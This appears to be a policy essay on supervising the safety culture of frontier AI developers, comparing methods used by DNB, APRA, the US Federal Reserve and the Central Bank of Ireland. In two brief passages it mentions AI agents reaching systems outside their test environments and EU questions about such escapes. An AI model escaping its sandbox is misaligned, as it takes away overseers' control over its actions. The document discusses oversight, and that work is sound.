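# Comparing the safety culture of AI developers when there are only a few to compare

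## What supervisors gain by comparing firms

Bank supervisors judge a bank's culture partly by comparing it with other banks. They put the same questions to several institutions in the same period and look for where one differs from the rest. Several authors have proposed that governments oversee frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, much as they oversee banks. Only a handful of such companies exist, which limits what a supervisor can learn by comparing them.

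### Supervision, rules and audits

Supervision is continuing oversight of named firms by officials who have access to information and discretion to press for changes. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay by Wills for the research organisation GovAI, traces this access and discretion to the oversight of banks. Bank supervisors read internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at every level, look at new products before they go on sale and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. They can make requests without first opening a formal investigation.

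Lawmakers decide in advance what every firm must do, and officials punish violations afterwards. An auditor checks a firm against a standard at one point in time. If the concern is whether staff report their own mistakes, lawmakers can require every firm to set up a reporting channel, and an auditor can confirm that the channel exists and that the firm has a written procedure for it. A supervisor can notice that nobody has used the channel since spring, ask several engineers why, raise the answer with management, and return in the autumn to see whether anything has changed.

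Auditors may also depend on the goodwill of the firms they examine. Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

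### Risk culture and safety culture

Risk culture means the shared habits and norms that decide how people in a firm notice, discuss, escalate and act on risks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, borrowed nearly the same definition from a banking association for the consultative draft of the FSB's *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013). The draft lists four indicators of a sound risk culture:

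- tone from the top, meaning that directors and senior managers behave as they tell others to behave
- accountability, meaning that employees understand the firm's approach to risk and know that they will answer for what they do
- effective challenge, meaning that people can question a decision and get a hearing
- incentives, meaning that pay and promotion reward careful handling of risk

Safety culture is the same idea applied to the risk of accidents and serious harm from AI systems. For example, an engineer might see that an AI agent being tested has reached a computer outside its test environment. Safety culture includes whether she mentions it that afternoon, whether her manager thanks her or seems annoyed, and whether anyone stops the test.

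Supervisors began examining culture because they believe that bad habits precede poor results. In the FSB's 2014 press release on its final guidance, Julie Dickson, then head of Canada's financial supervisor, described risk culture as a long-standing but informal part of supervision and stressed intervening early, before behavioural weaknesses take root. *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture*, from De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, likewise says DNB's staff learned from experience that risky behaviour often lies behind poor financial results. These judgments by practitioners looking back on crises make the link plausible but do not measure its strength.

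In its final *Guidance* (2014), the FSB declined to define a "target" culture, and DNB prescribes no single model because institutions differ. DNB's supervisors examine how a board makes decisions, leads and communicates, and then the group dynamics and ingrained beliefs behind this behaviour. Without a fixed standard, a supervisor who finds that junior staff rarely contradict their managers still has to decide whether this is unusual, and the obvious way is to compare the firm with others.

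### Four uses of a horizontal review

A horizontal review examines several firms on the same questions in the same period, so that a supervisor can compare them. If it covers a single theme, it is called a thematic review. The method is established practice in banking. The FSB noted that by 2013 some authorities had run horizontal reviews of how institutions make decisions or manage risks to their reputation. Supervisors can gain four different things from such a review, illustrated here with invented figures on the reporting of mistakes.

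Suppose 60 per cent of staff at one firm say they would tell a manager about their own mistake the same day. A supervisor cannot tell from that number alone whether the firm has a problem. It looks low if the share at comparable firms runs from 80 to 90 per cent, but rather good if it runs from 40 to 65. Comparison also helps examiners calibrate their judgment, since an official who has only ever seen one company easily assumes that its habits are normal.

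A supervisor can also find good practices that other firms can copy. The firm with the highest share may owe it to a simple habit, such as senior engineers opening a weekly meeting with an error of their own. An official who has visited all the firms can describe the habit to the rest, who might never hear of it from a competitor. Wills expects supervisors of AI developers to begin with this kind of work, well before they use any sanction.

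Comparing firms can reveal a weakness they all share. For example, staff at every firm may report mistakes readily but never hear what happened to their reports. A ranking would not show this, because no firm would stand out. A supervisor can see the pattern by comparing the firms' answers side by side, but to recognise it as a weakness, the supervisor needs some idea of proper follow-up that doesn't come from the firms. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics faulted bank supervisors for studying institutions in isolation and missing the risks that arose between them. Supervisors responded by giving more weight to horizontal examinations.

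Finally, comparison gives the supervisor an argument to put to a board. The FSB wanted supervisors to take behavioural findings to the board, which it held ultimately responsible for risk culture, but directors can easily dismiss such a finding as one official's impression. If they hear that their engineers keep quiet about mistakes, they can also reply that engineers everywhere do. They can no longer say this once the supervisor shows that staff at competing firms speak up more readily while doing similar work under similar deadlines.

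Having few firms to compare harms some of the four uses more than others. To pass on a good practice, a supervisor needs only one firm that has it and another that could adopt it. To calibrate, the supervisor needs enough comparable firms to see how much results ordinarily vary. The supervisor may even find it easier to establish that a weakness is common to the whole industry when the industry is small enough to examine in full. A comparison can persuade a board only as long as the directors accept that the other firms resemble their own, and with few firms they will find it easier to say that none does.

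### The case for supervising frontier developers

No government yet supervises AI developers the way bank supervisors oversee banks, so what follows is a proposal. Wills argues that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules written now will soon be outdated, and that strict rules might hold back useful work too early because many of the gravest risks are still speculative. Supervisors could meanwhile build expertise, watch for early signs of trouble and tighten oversight if evidence of danger appeared. Wills points to aviation, nuclear power, food and drugs, and environmental protection as fields in which governments already supervise firms that know more than the officials do.

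In his design, a law would forbid developers from certain activities, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Developers would send regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information, sit in on internal meetings and learn about unannounced capabilities. If a risk were serious, they could delay a release, require modifications or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

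In the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective outweighs the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could succeed. He holds that frontier developers meet these conditions and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples. Much of the dispute is about the first condition. Someone who thinks published safety plans and independent audits are enough has no reason to accept the drawbacks of supervision, which Wills concedes are real: arbitrary decisions, firms unsure how to comply, officials who grow deferential to an industry that could pay them far more, overzealous officials who block beneficial products, and a new target for hackers who want the companies' secrets.

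Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Any oversight of culture also has to focus on the company, since cultural habits belong to its people and persist from one model to the next.

A later argument extends Wills's proposal to dedicated, continuous supervision. "Continuous" means that the supervisor receives information all year through routine reports and regular meetings, supplemented by unscheduled inquiries and occasional deep examinations. "Dedicated" means that a team works on one firm long enough to know its people and practices. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The team can have permanent desks inside the company, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants,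 but doesn't need them.

The case for this more intensive form of oversight rests on several features that AI shares with banking and nuclear power. Firms can game predictable inspections, outsiders struggle to understand such complicated organisations, and things can go wrong between scheduled visits. The last point matters especially for AI developers, because a company may use its most capable models internally, including for AI research, long before it releases them. Examiners who arrive only at each release would miss that period.

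Advocates admit that the analogy with banking and nuclear power has gaps, because those industries have widely accepted measures of risk, while AI has no agreed way to measure a model's safety. They also admit that a team that spends years with one firm may come to share its outlook. The usual remedies include more horizontal examination, rotating staff between firms, and making officials wait before they can take a job in the industry. A supervisor that assigned a dedicated team to each firm would therefore have more need to compare firms.

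Yet the advocates treat the small number of firms purely as an advantage, because dedicated teams are expensive and a government can afford them for only a few firms. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants and eight bank holding companies under the fullest form of supervision, compared with perhaps three to six American companies at the frontier of AI. Wills, in his summary, suggests starting with the developers of the most capable systems but does not discuss how few there are. Neither argument addresses the problem that, with so few firms, each dedicated team has very little to compare its own firm against.

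### Who oversees the culture of AI developers in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no public body appears to supervise the culture of AI developers. The European Commission comes closest. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

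Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon in November that the office had asked the largest companies what measures they had in place, how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models already on the market. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many times AI agents had escaped their test environments, which models were involved and which cases occurred in Europe. Her account, in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), contains nothing about culture. She said investigations were possible but announced none. Questioning several companies in the same weeks resembles the start of a horizontal review, though one of testing and monitoring.

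The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) would already support questions about culture, because it includes a commitment to promote "a healthy risk culture". Its example indicators include anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns, internal reporting channels that people actually use, and no retaliation against anyone who informs the authorities. Signatories must also keep records of their risk processes and key decisions, which the AI Office can request. But the Code is optional, and companies may show compliance with the law by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The measure on culture does not require companies to send their survey results to anyone, and it contains no procedure for comparing them.

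US federal policy relies mainly on voluntary commitments. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 and promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee to review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that there is no formal enforcement mechanism. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Jay Clayton, who heads the federal task force on AI, wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", but the priority he named was incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*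 (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, but investigating suspected wrongdoing differs from continuing oversight.

The states have gone further, mostly through disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes California's frontier AI law as a system in which companies design and disclose their own risk management while public bodies verify their claims. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has adopted rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection, according to Tam's *United States*. Connecticut's rules cover one part of safety culture, the freedom to speak up. In November, an expert panel in California recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself, which would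 answer the complaint about soft pressure. Jefferson Public Radio reported these as recommendations for future legislation.

Anthropic has given six outside researchers the same access to its internal systems and safety practices as employees have, according to *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times. This private arrangement may provide the closest look inside a developer, and the researchers may well learn a good deal about how people there handle mistakes. But they are not public officials, and with access to only one company, they have nothing to compare it with.

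### Three questions that a small number raises

A public supervisor comparing the culture of frontier developers would have to decide what it could infer from the results. When one firm out of a handful scores below the others, the gap may reflect a weak culture, a different kind of business or chance differences in who answered the survey. The supervisor would then have to decide what to report, because readers who know the industry may recognise the firm behind an unnamed finding, and perhaps the team or the person. It would also have to work out what it could enforce against a company that knows few others could take its place.

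## How bank supervisors compare culture across institutions

Two financial supervisors have published detailed accounts of how they examine culture at several firms. Examiners from DNB, the Dutch central bank, read a bank's papers, interview its directors and sit in on a board meeting. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which oversees banks, insurers and pension funds, sends the same questionnaire to every employee at each firm and compares the answers. Both methods are established practice, but they yield fewer close comparisons than one might expect. Since October 2025, the US Federal Reserve has also restricted horizontal reviews of large banks, which examine several banks on the same topic.

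### How DNB examines a bank

DNB gives two dates for the start of this work. *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, its 2015 book for supervisors elsewhere, dates the programme from 2010. The introduction to DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) gives 2011, but the same document later compares recent findings with those from 2010 to 2015. DNB probably set up the programme in 2010 and ran its first thematic review, on how institutions make decisions, in 2011.

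DNB selects institutions by risk. Sometimes a sector-wide analysis identifies a firm, for example because its board has changed substantially. At other times a firm's day-to-day supervisors ask for help. In one case, a medium-sized firm kept breaking rules despite a fine and a clearer role for its risk managers, and its supervisors felt they were missing something about how people there behaved.

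DNB's thematic reviews first covered decision-making, then board effectiveness, the capacity to carry out major changes, and risk culture. When DNB examines boards or risk culture, it follows much the same steps whether it is looking at one firm or several.

The examiners begin with documents on the firm's market, business model, committees, codes of conduct and pay incentives, along with any surveys of staff satisfaction. From these they form a central question, such as whether the management board or the supervisory board is really in charge. Then they pick one strategic decision the firm has taken, perhaps a merger or a product launch, and trace it from start to finish. A real decision lets them ask specific questions, such as who spoke, whom the board consulted, and who gave way.

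DNB's examiners meet the firm's management board in person before they collect more information. The firm must take part, but the examiners need its directors to talk openly, and DNB's staff have found it best to admit this tension at the start.

DNB then gathers evidence in five ways, because each has weaknesses that the others can offset. The examiners read the minutes and analyses behind the chosen decision. They also ask each director to complete a self-assessment on topics such as how the board communicates and how its members get along. Some directors have instead sent back a CV or a letter saying they did not understand the questions, but DNB generally insists on an answer.

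Interviews are the core of the method. The examiners work from a prepared set of questions but can follow up on whatever comes up, and they take notes detailed enough to quote from. They ask people what they did, what led to it, and how they understand it. They also listen for recurring words. At one firm, the directors mentioned "respect" so often that the examiners asked each of them what it meant. The examiners concluded that the board members were still getting to know one another and that their politeness was keeping them from criticizing plainly.

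A survey shows whether lower-level employees see things as the directors do. Staff say how far they agree with various statements, for example that managers live up to the firm's declared values, and answer some open questions. Finally, two examiners attend a board meeting. They watch who speaks, for how long, and whose remarks change the discussion, and pay little attention to the subject. DNB accepts that nobody can draw major conclusions from a single meeting. It usually schedules the visit late in the examination, to check what the other evidence suggests.

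### How DNB scores what it finds

The scoring has five steps. Each interviewer first sorts their own findings into strengths and risks. The team then pools them and accepts a conclusion only if several kinds of evidence support it. Next, colleagues who took no part in the examination, including some from the Netherlands' other financial supervisor, the Authority for the Financial Markets, challenge the findings. The team settles on a final assessment, and the colleagues challenge it once more. DNB spends a good deal of time on these sessions because it expects its examiners' training and experience to bias them.

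DNB rates the result red, orange or green. Red means the firm must change soon and DNB will apply formal pressure; boards in this group typically cannot see that their behaviour is a problem. Orange means there are serious risks, which usually have not yet led to major financial trouble, so DNB explains what it expects and presses the board to change over a longer period. Green calls for little more than encouragement.

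These colours show how urgently a firm needs to change, not how it ranks against other firms, and DNB could in principle give every bank in a thematic review the same one. An examiner can therefore rate a firm red without a peer group to compare it with. Examiners do compare firms, but less formally, using what they remember of other boards and what they learn from colleagues who supervise other institutions. This makes the method usable in a small industry, but it relies heavily on the examiners' judgment.

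DNB reports back to the board mainly through conversation. Its staff believe that a letter or slide presentation rarely changes directors, so they confront the board with the patterns they have seen, say what they expect, and return later to check. DNB also sends the firm a confidential written report. Some examinations have led to the dismissal of board members.

### What DNB found at different banks

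By 2015 DNB had carried out just over 50 assessments. A table in its book lists 20 at banks, 17 at insurers, 11 at pension funds and 6 at trust offices, which adds up to 54, though the text gives 52. More than half of the boards showed serious cultural problems. Typical examples were a dominant chief executive whom nobody contradicted, and decisions taken informally so that the official committees hardly mattered.

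The 2023 review covers 19 banks, nine of them from outside the Netherlands, which DNB examined from 2015 onwards. It groups the findings into patterns:

- At about half of the banks, employees regarded senior management as role models. At the other half they saw little good example from the top.
- Half had an overly positive view of their own risk culture. Senior managers at one bank thought themselves "invincible" in managing risk.
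- Over half had boards whose members felt little connection with one another and shared little information.
- At almost a third, senior managers had difficulty handling conflict.

DNB also reports progress since the earlier period. Most of the 19 had worked on how they make decisions, and boards gave culture more systematic attention.

These shares are hard to generalise. With 19 banks, a single bank changes a share by about five percentage points. DNB also examined most of them because it already had concerns, so the figures probably show more problems than a random sample of banks would. A supervisor can use them to decide which problems to look for, but not to estimate how common those problems are in the industry.

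In the same review, DNB's staff write that comparisons between organisations are possible "only … to a certain extent", because they tailor each examination to the firm. In one of their cases, examiners saw slow decisions, rival groups on the board and too little involvement of the risk managers at two banks. A questionnaire about such behaviour might well have given both banks the same score. But at one, the dispute was about the bank's purpose, and so about how much weight its risk managers should carry against its business side. At the other, directors disagreed over whether loyal veterans or newcomers should lead the bank. Because the disputes differed, the two boards needed different conversations among different people.

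DNB can make a more reliable comparison when it has examined the same bank several times. At one bank, called Bank B in the review, examiners first found managers who rushed to fix problems without looking for the cause. Later they found that the board was setting a better example and had begun to investigate causes, although staff still had little room to discuss how they worked together. The bank's business and history changed less between visits than they would differ between two banks.

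It is unclear how much good this does. An independent consultancy's study, which drew on board members of nine institutions, leading experts and others, reported that the method was well received. Conley, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?*, interviewed officials and bankers and also found the response generally positive, but concluded that the tangible effect "remains unproven". They suspected that the positive response depended on Dutch business culture and might not be repeated in a larger banking system. The euro area's banking supervisors have nonetheless incorporated the method, and the Central Bank of Ireland used it in a review of its own.

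### APRA's survey of every employee

APRA puts far more weight on direct comparison. Its *Transforming risk culture* describes a questionnaire that APRA tried out at ten general insurers between March and April 2021. APRA invited all of the insurers' employees, about 11,600 people, to answer roughly 40 questions on ten dimensions of risk culture, including decision-making and challenge, and responsibility and accountability. Participation was voluntary, and APRA anonymised the answers.

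On average, 62 per cent of invited staff responded. One question tested whether people were reading carefully, and APRA discarded the replies of the 20 per cent, on average, who got it wrong. That share was noticeably higher than in surveys APRA had carried out at single firms. Applying those averages to the whole group gives roughly 5,750 usable replies, from about half of the staff invited. People who ignore a survey or click through it without reading may differ from those who answer carefully, and nobody knows in which direction.

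APRA then calculated the share of respondents at each firm who agreed or strongly agreed with the statements for each dimension. It ranked the ten firms by this share and divided them into a top quarter, a middle half and a bottom quarter. Two insurers ranked in the top quarter on most dimensions. Bottom-quarter results were spread across more firms, though four firms had most of them.

A quartile shows where a firm ranks, but not how far it is from the others or whether its practice is good enough. Suppose agreement at ten insurers ran from 81 to 85 per cent. Two or three of them would still be in the bottom quarter, despite being at most four percentage points below the top. If every firm were poor, two or three would still be in the top quarter. APRA's staff recognised this problem and warned that even top-quarter firms had room to improve on all ten dimensions. Quartiles don't work with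 only five firms, since a quarter of five is little more than one firm.

The survey also let APRA compare individual departments. It could compare the underwriters at one insurer with that insurer's other departments and with underwriters at the other nine insurers. Underwriting and customer service were among the most negative departments, while financial control and the legal, compliance and risk staff were the most positive. A firm with many underwriters might therefore score below a rival even if underwriters at both firms felt the same. Comparing people who do the same kind of work removes this distortion but leaves fewer people in each comparison.

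### From ten insurers to 61 institutions

Between October and December 2021, APRA sent about 165,500 survey invitations to employees of 18 banks and similar deposit-takers. APRA's *No room for complacency on bank risk culture* describes the group as the five largest banks and 13 others, a mix of regional banks, branches and subsidiaries of foreign banks, and customer-owned institutions. Far fewer people failed the attention check than in the pilot, but most employees at the largest banks did not respond.

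| | Ten insurers (pilot) | Five largest banks | 13 other banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response rate | 62% | 42% | 59% |
| Failed the attention check | 20% | 6% | 7% |

Staff at the largest banks and at foreign banks agreed with the statements about equally often, while staff at regional and customer-owned institutions agreed less often. APRA attributed this to differences in how complex the businesses were and therefore how mature their risk management was. If APRA is right, a small mutual that scores below a national bank may still have a typical culture for a mutual. The supervisor would need to compare it with other mutuals, which again leaves a smaller group.

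Banks differed widely on some survey questions. When APRA asked executives whether people across the organisation understood who was responsible for which risks, the share agreeing varied by 42 percentage points from the highest bank to the lowest. The survey also found differences between groups of staff within banks, which a supervisor can look for even in a single firm. Three-quarters of executives thought their bank had committed enough resources to improving risk management, while legal, risk and compliance staff were far less positive. Executives and staff who manage nobody differed by eight points on feeling safe to speak up and on whether people admit their mistakes.

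APRA reports that, for most of the banks, the areas where staff agreed least were often ones its supervisors had already marked for improvement. This suggests that the survey picks up something real, but it is weaker evidence than an independent test, because the people who made the comparison worked for the organisation that designed the survey. APRA describes the answers as employees' perceptions at one moment and does not treat them as its assessment of a bank. In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, a collection of supervisors' views, Mark Roe, a former head of risk culture at APRA, likewise presents the survey as one of several tools.

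Each participating firm received its own results and met with APRA to discuss them. Australian boards must already form a view of their institution's risk culture and identify changes it needs, and they can use APRA's report to do so.

By November 2022 APRA had sent its questionnaire to more than 230,000 employees at 61 institutions, according to the general manager responsible (Stuart Bingham (2022), in *The power of "Why"*). These were the ten insurers in the pilot, the 18 banks, and 33 other insurers and pension funds. APRA wanted to repeat the survey periodically to follow each firm over time, but in its article on the banks it had not yet decided when or how often. It appears not to have run a later round. Without one, APRA has a broad snapshot of Australian finance but cannot use the survey to see whether a firm's culture is improving.

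### How many banks are in a comparison

The 61 institutions belong to different industries, so only some of them are peers for any one firm. The pilot compared ten insurers. The 18 banks fall into four types, and only five belong to the type made up of the largest banks. An Australian bank of that size therefore has four close peers in the country.

DNB's groups of comparable firms are also smaller than its totals. Its 50-odd assessments by 2015 were spread over five years and four kinds of institution, and its examiners studied each firm closely, with questions tailored to it. The 19 banks in the later review include retail banks, wholesale banks and mixtures of both. In the United States, too, the bank holding companies under the fullest supervision do not greatly outnumber the frontier AI developers.

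Supervisors of the largest banks have worked with small groups for years, so it is misleading to contrast banking, with its many peers, and AI, with its few. But these supervisors have some help that a supervisor of AI developers would lack at first. In Australia, 13 other banks do related work under the same rules as the five largest, so APRA can at least see whether a weakness is specific to large banks. DNB's examiners have been inside dozens of boardrooms, and they can compare notes with supervisors in other countries who know banks of similar size. The group of largest banks is still small, but such experience makes a surprising result easier to interpret.

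### The Federal Reserve's restriction

American supervisors have recently become more sceptical of horizontal reviews in general, not just reviews of culture. On 29 October 2025, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) instructed the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff to stop conducting them at the largest banks, and in a second portfolio of large and foreign banks, unless the Deputy Director of Supervision approves. To approve a review, the Deputy Director must find that its benefits outweigh its costs, counting only benefits to the safety and soundness of the banks under review or to the stability of the US financial system.

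In any review that goes ahead, staff must measure the banks against supervisory expectations, the stated levels of practice that a bank is asked to meet regardless of what its peers do, and "not against whatever practice within the peer group is considered to be the best". They must also share the results, including comparisons across the group, confidentially with the banks they reviewed.

*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced the earlier document on 21 April 2026. It kept all three rules, changing only the label for the portfolio of largest banks. It also encourages banks to report any failure by supervisory staff to follow the principles, which gives examiners a reason to follow them.

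Aiken and Williams say the wider change is meant to help examiners find the gravest threats to a bank early and spend less time on procedures and paperwork that do not endanger it. They give no separate argument for restricting horizontal reviews, but one is that these reviews take up staff time at every bank in the group, including those that have given no cause for concern. The case for the rule against measuring by the best peer is stronger. If one of eight banks adopts an excellent way of tracking errors and the supervisor treats it as the new minimum, the other seven immediately become deficient, although none has become less safe. They may then copy the procedure whether or not it suits them. Banks that must meet a stated expectation at least know beforehand what the supervisor will require.

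Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who led its supervision until early 2025, has publicly opposed the wider loosening of supervision. The approval test for horizontal reviews requires an official to judge a review's benefits before anyone has carried it out. This is reasonable when there is already a known problem to investigate. It works badly for a weakness that all the banks share, because each examiner sees the weakness at one bank and may take it for a local habit, and the comparison that would show its true extent needs approval first. The decision depends largely on how the Deputy Director weighs the chance of an unexpected discovery, and the principles give no guidance on that.

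The rule on expectations is also harder to apply to culture than to capital or liquidity. A supervisor can state how much capital a bank needs without looking at any other bank, but it can't as easily state how often junior staff should contradict their managers or how quickly they should report a mistake. Both DNB and the Financial Stability Board have refused to prescribe a single culture. Supervisors usually learn what to expect by looking at several firms. They could still separate setting expectations from judging firms by first comparing firms to learn what is achievable, then publishing an expectation, and judging each firm against it only after that.

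Other parts of the April 2026 principles make it harder for staff to act on culture in any form. Staff may now formally demand correction on safety and soundness grounds only if a deficiency has caused significant financial harm or would, if left alone, create a significant probability of it. A loss that would leave the bank less than well capitalised clearly qualifies. Staff also need enough evidence to make their estimate plausible. An examiner who finds that traders are afraid to report errors would struggle to connect this to a loss of a given size, particularly when even the longest-running programme of culture supervision has no proven effect. The examiner can still raise the problem as an observation, but the bank does not have to act on it.

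The two supervisors also disagree about what to do once a firm has made a change. Guynn and Williams tell staff to close a finding as soon as the bank has fixed the deficiency, without testing whether the fix lasts, and to issue a new finding if the problem returns. This keeps a finding from staying open for years after the bank has dealt with it. DNB's examiners keep watching because they expect organisations to relapse into old habits. The American rule seems sensible for a missing control or an out-of-date procedure. But when the deficiency is that people keep quiet about mistakes, a supervisor who closes the finding after a new policy and a round of training will not yet know whether anyone has started to speak up about them.

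## Culture reviews of a handful of firms

In 2018 the Central Bank of Ireland reviewed the culture of the country's five main retail banks. Audit regulators in Britain and the United States have run similar reviews of their largest audit firms, covering eight and six firms respectively. Such reviews are established practice in these industries, and they are close precedents for comparing frontier AI developers because each regulator had only a few large firms to examine.

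### Five banks after a scandal

The Irish review followed a scandal over tracker mortgages, home loans whose interest rate follows that of the European Central Bank. Lenders had wrongly taken customers off these loans or refused them loans their contracts entitled them to. By February 2019 the Central Bank of Ireland had made lenders return €647 million to 39,800 customers, some of whom had lost their homes, according to *Why culture matters* (2019) by Rowland, then the bank's director general for financial conduct.

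In October 2017 Ireland's finance minister asked the Central Bank of Ireland to report on the current culture of the retail banks. *Behaviour and Culture of the Irish Retail Banks* (2018) covers Allied Irish Banks, Bank of Ireland, permanent tsb, Ulster Bank Ireland and KBC Bank Ireland. All five were facing enforcement proceedings over tracker mortgages, so the examiners had no untainted bank to use as an example.

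### How the Irish review worked

The Central Bank carried out the review with DNB, in a joint team that included behavioural psychologists and specialists in conduct, governance and financial soundness. The team combined DNB's method with the Central Bank's own questions about how firms treat consumers. It focused on each bank's executive committee, the senior managers who run the bank day to day.

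| Evidence | All five banks | Average per bank |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | about 1,400 hours | 280 hours |
| Decisions traced | about 10 | 2 |
| Surveys | over 500 | 100 |
| Written self-assessments | 75 | 15 |
| Interviews | 75 (112 hours) | 15 |
| Executive meetings observed | 10 (over 30 hours) | 2 |

The examiners chose recent decisions that involved several parts of the bank and required it to balance customers' interests against profit. They could ask, for instance, whether anyone had brought up the effect on customers, but they did not judge whether the bank had decided correctly.

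The Central Bank gave the same survey at every bank to the managers just below the executive committee and to others who had played a key part in the traced decisions. They had to complete it, so the Central Bank avoided the low response that APRA had from staff at Australia's largest banks. But managers who must answer a supervisor's questions about their own bosses may answer cautiously.

About 15 people at each bank also answered open questions in writing, which helped the examiners prepare to interview them. Most sat on the executive committee. The others included board members, risk and compliance staff, and people who knew the traced decisions well. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half, and some transcripts ran to 45 pages.

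The examiners assessed each of the five banks separately, using the same method. At least two of them attended every interview and every observed meeting. They organised the material with software, and colleagues then challenged their interpretations, as at DNB. They had no formula for turning 15 interviews and 100 surveys into a conclusion, and the Central Bank acknowledged that the review depended on expert judgment.

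As with DNB's red, orange and green ratings, the conclusion about each bank did not depend on its rank. If KBC had dropped out halfway through, the examiners could have kept their conclusions about the other four, whereas in a ranking every bank below KBC would have moved up.

### A judgment without a model culture

The Central Bank called its outcomes "not normative", meaning that they do not prescribe what culture a bank should have. Yet it also judged the banks' consumer-focused cultures to be under-developed, which requires a standard. The two statements are compatible if the standard is a purpose banks must serve, rather than a particular way of working. Irish banks had a legal duty to act in their customers' best interests. The examiners looked for habits that interfered with this duty and left each bank to work out how to change them.

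The Central Bank's review recommends inclusive and collaborative leadership over "command and control", so a bank could object that the Central Bank still preferred some habits to others. But the recommendation is for banks that are trying to reform themselves, and the review accepts that a more directive style may suit a crisis.

### What the examiners found at the five banks

The Central Bank gave the banks credit for some progress. They had begun to consider customers in their strategies and procedures, and members of the executive committees were more willing to challenge one another. But it also found five patterns of behaviour that could hold them back:

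- **Incomplete focus on customers.** Executives at some banks did not share an understanding of what putting customers first would require of them. One interviewee said that banks tend to do what they have always done and assess the effect on customers at the end.
- **Firefighting.** Several executive committees spent their time on urgent problems, many left over from the financial crisis, and had little left for planning.
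- **A return to giving orders.** Executives who were trying to lead more collaboratively sometimes went back to issuing instructions when they came under pressure.
- **Over-optimism.** Many banks measured their progress from the depths of the crisis and felt that, having survived it, they could manage anything. Many also expected newly appointed executives to solve problems that had other causes.
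- **Decisions passed upwards.** Senior managers took operational questions to the executive committee, whose agenda became congested.

The Central Bank reported that some banks were more advanced than others but that all had a considerable distance to go. It published no scores, ranking or count of the banks that showed each pattern, so a reader cannot tell whether "several" means three banks or four. Irish law limits what the Central Bank may disclose about any one bank, so it described only general patterns in public and sent each bank an individual report.

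The finding on over-optimism is a useful warning for anyone comparing a few firms. The executives had compared their bank with itself at its worst, which was a poor benchmark. The examiners could have made a similar mistake if they had compared the five banks only with one another, because all five had been through the same crisis and the best of them would have looked good. They could recognise the shared weakness because they also asked what serving customers would require. DNB's experience of banks elsewhere probably helped too.

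### What the design could not show

The Central Bank described its review as a snapshot of one layer of management. The examiners learned much more about how executives discussed a new product than about how branch staff sold it. They could tell whether a bank was improving only from what people there told them.

The examiners also could not easily separate causes that all five banks shared. The Central Bank suggested that firefighting was a remnant of the crisis, prolonged by old problems, new regulation, and pressure from politicians and the media. This is plausible, but executives at any large retail bank might behave the same way. The examiners would have needed similar banks that had escaped the crisis to find out. Rowland later said the Central Bank believed that the same risks were common across the financial industry. The review provides little evidence for this, since it covered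 only retail banks.

In a parallel assessment of diversity, the Central Bank did have figures from firms other than the five banks. It must approve senior appointments at all the financial firms it regulates, and it had received more than 20,800 applications between 2012 and 2017. About 20 per cent of the applications from the five banks were for women, much the same as in the wider sector. The Central Bank still considered the imbalance a risk because it believes that groups of similar people challenge one another less.

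The same figures show that a gap between two firms may mean little. The share of applications that were for women ranged from 18 to 27 per cent across the five banks. The banks submitted 211 applications in total, or about 42 each if spread evenly. On that assumption, the nine-point gap amounts to about four people over six years.

### What changed at the Irish banks

The Central Bank required each bank to submit a detailed action plan for its own problems, and supervisors were to assess the plans and track their progress. Because there were only five banks, one senior official, Rowland, was able to meet every board in person over the following months to explain what the Central Bank expected and to judge how committed the directors were to change.

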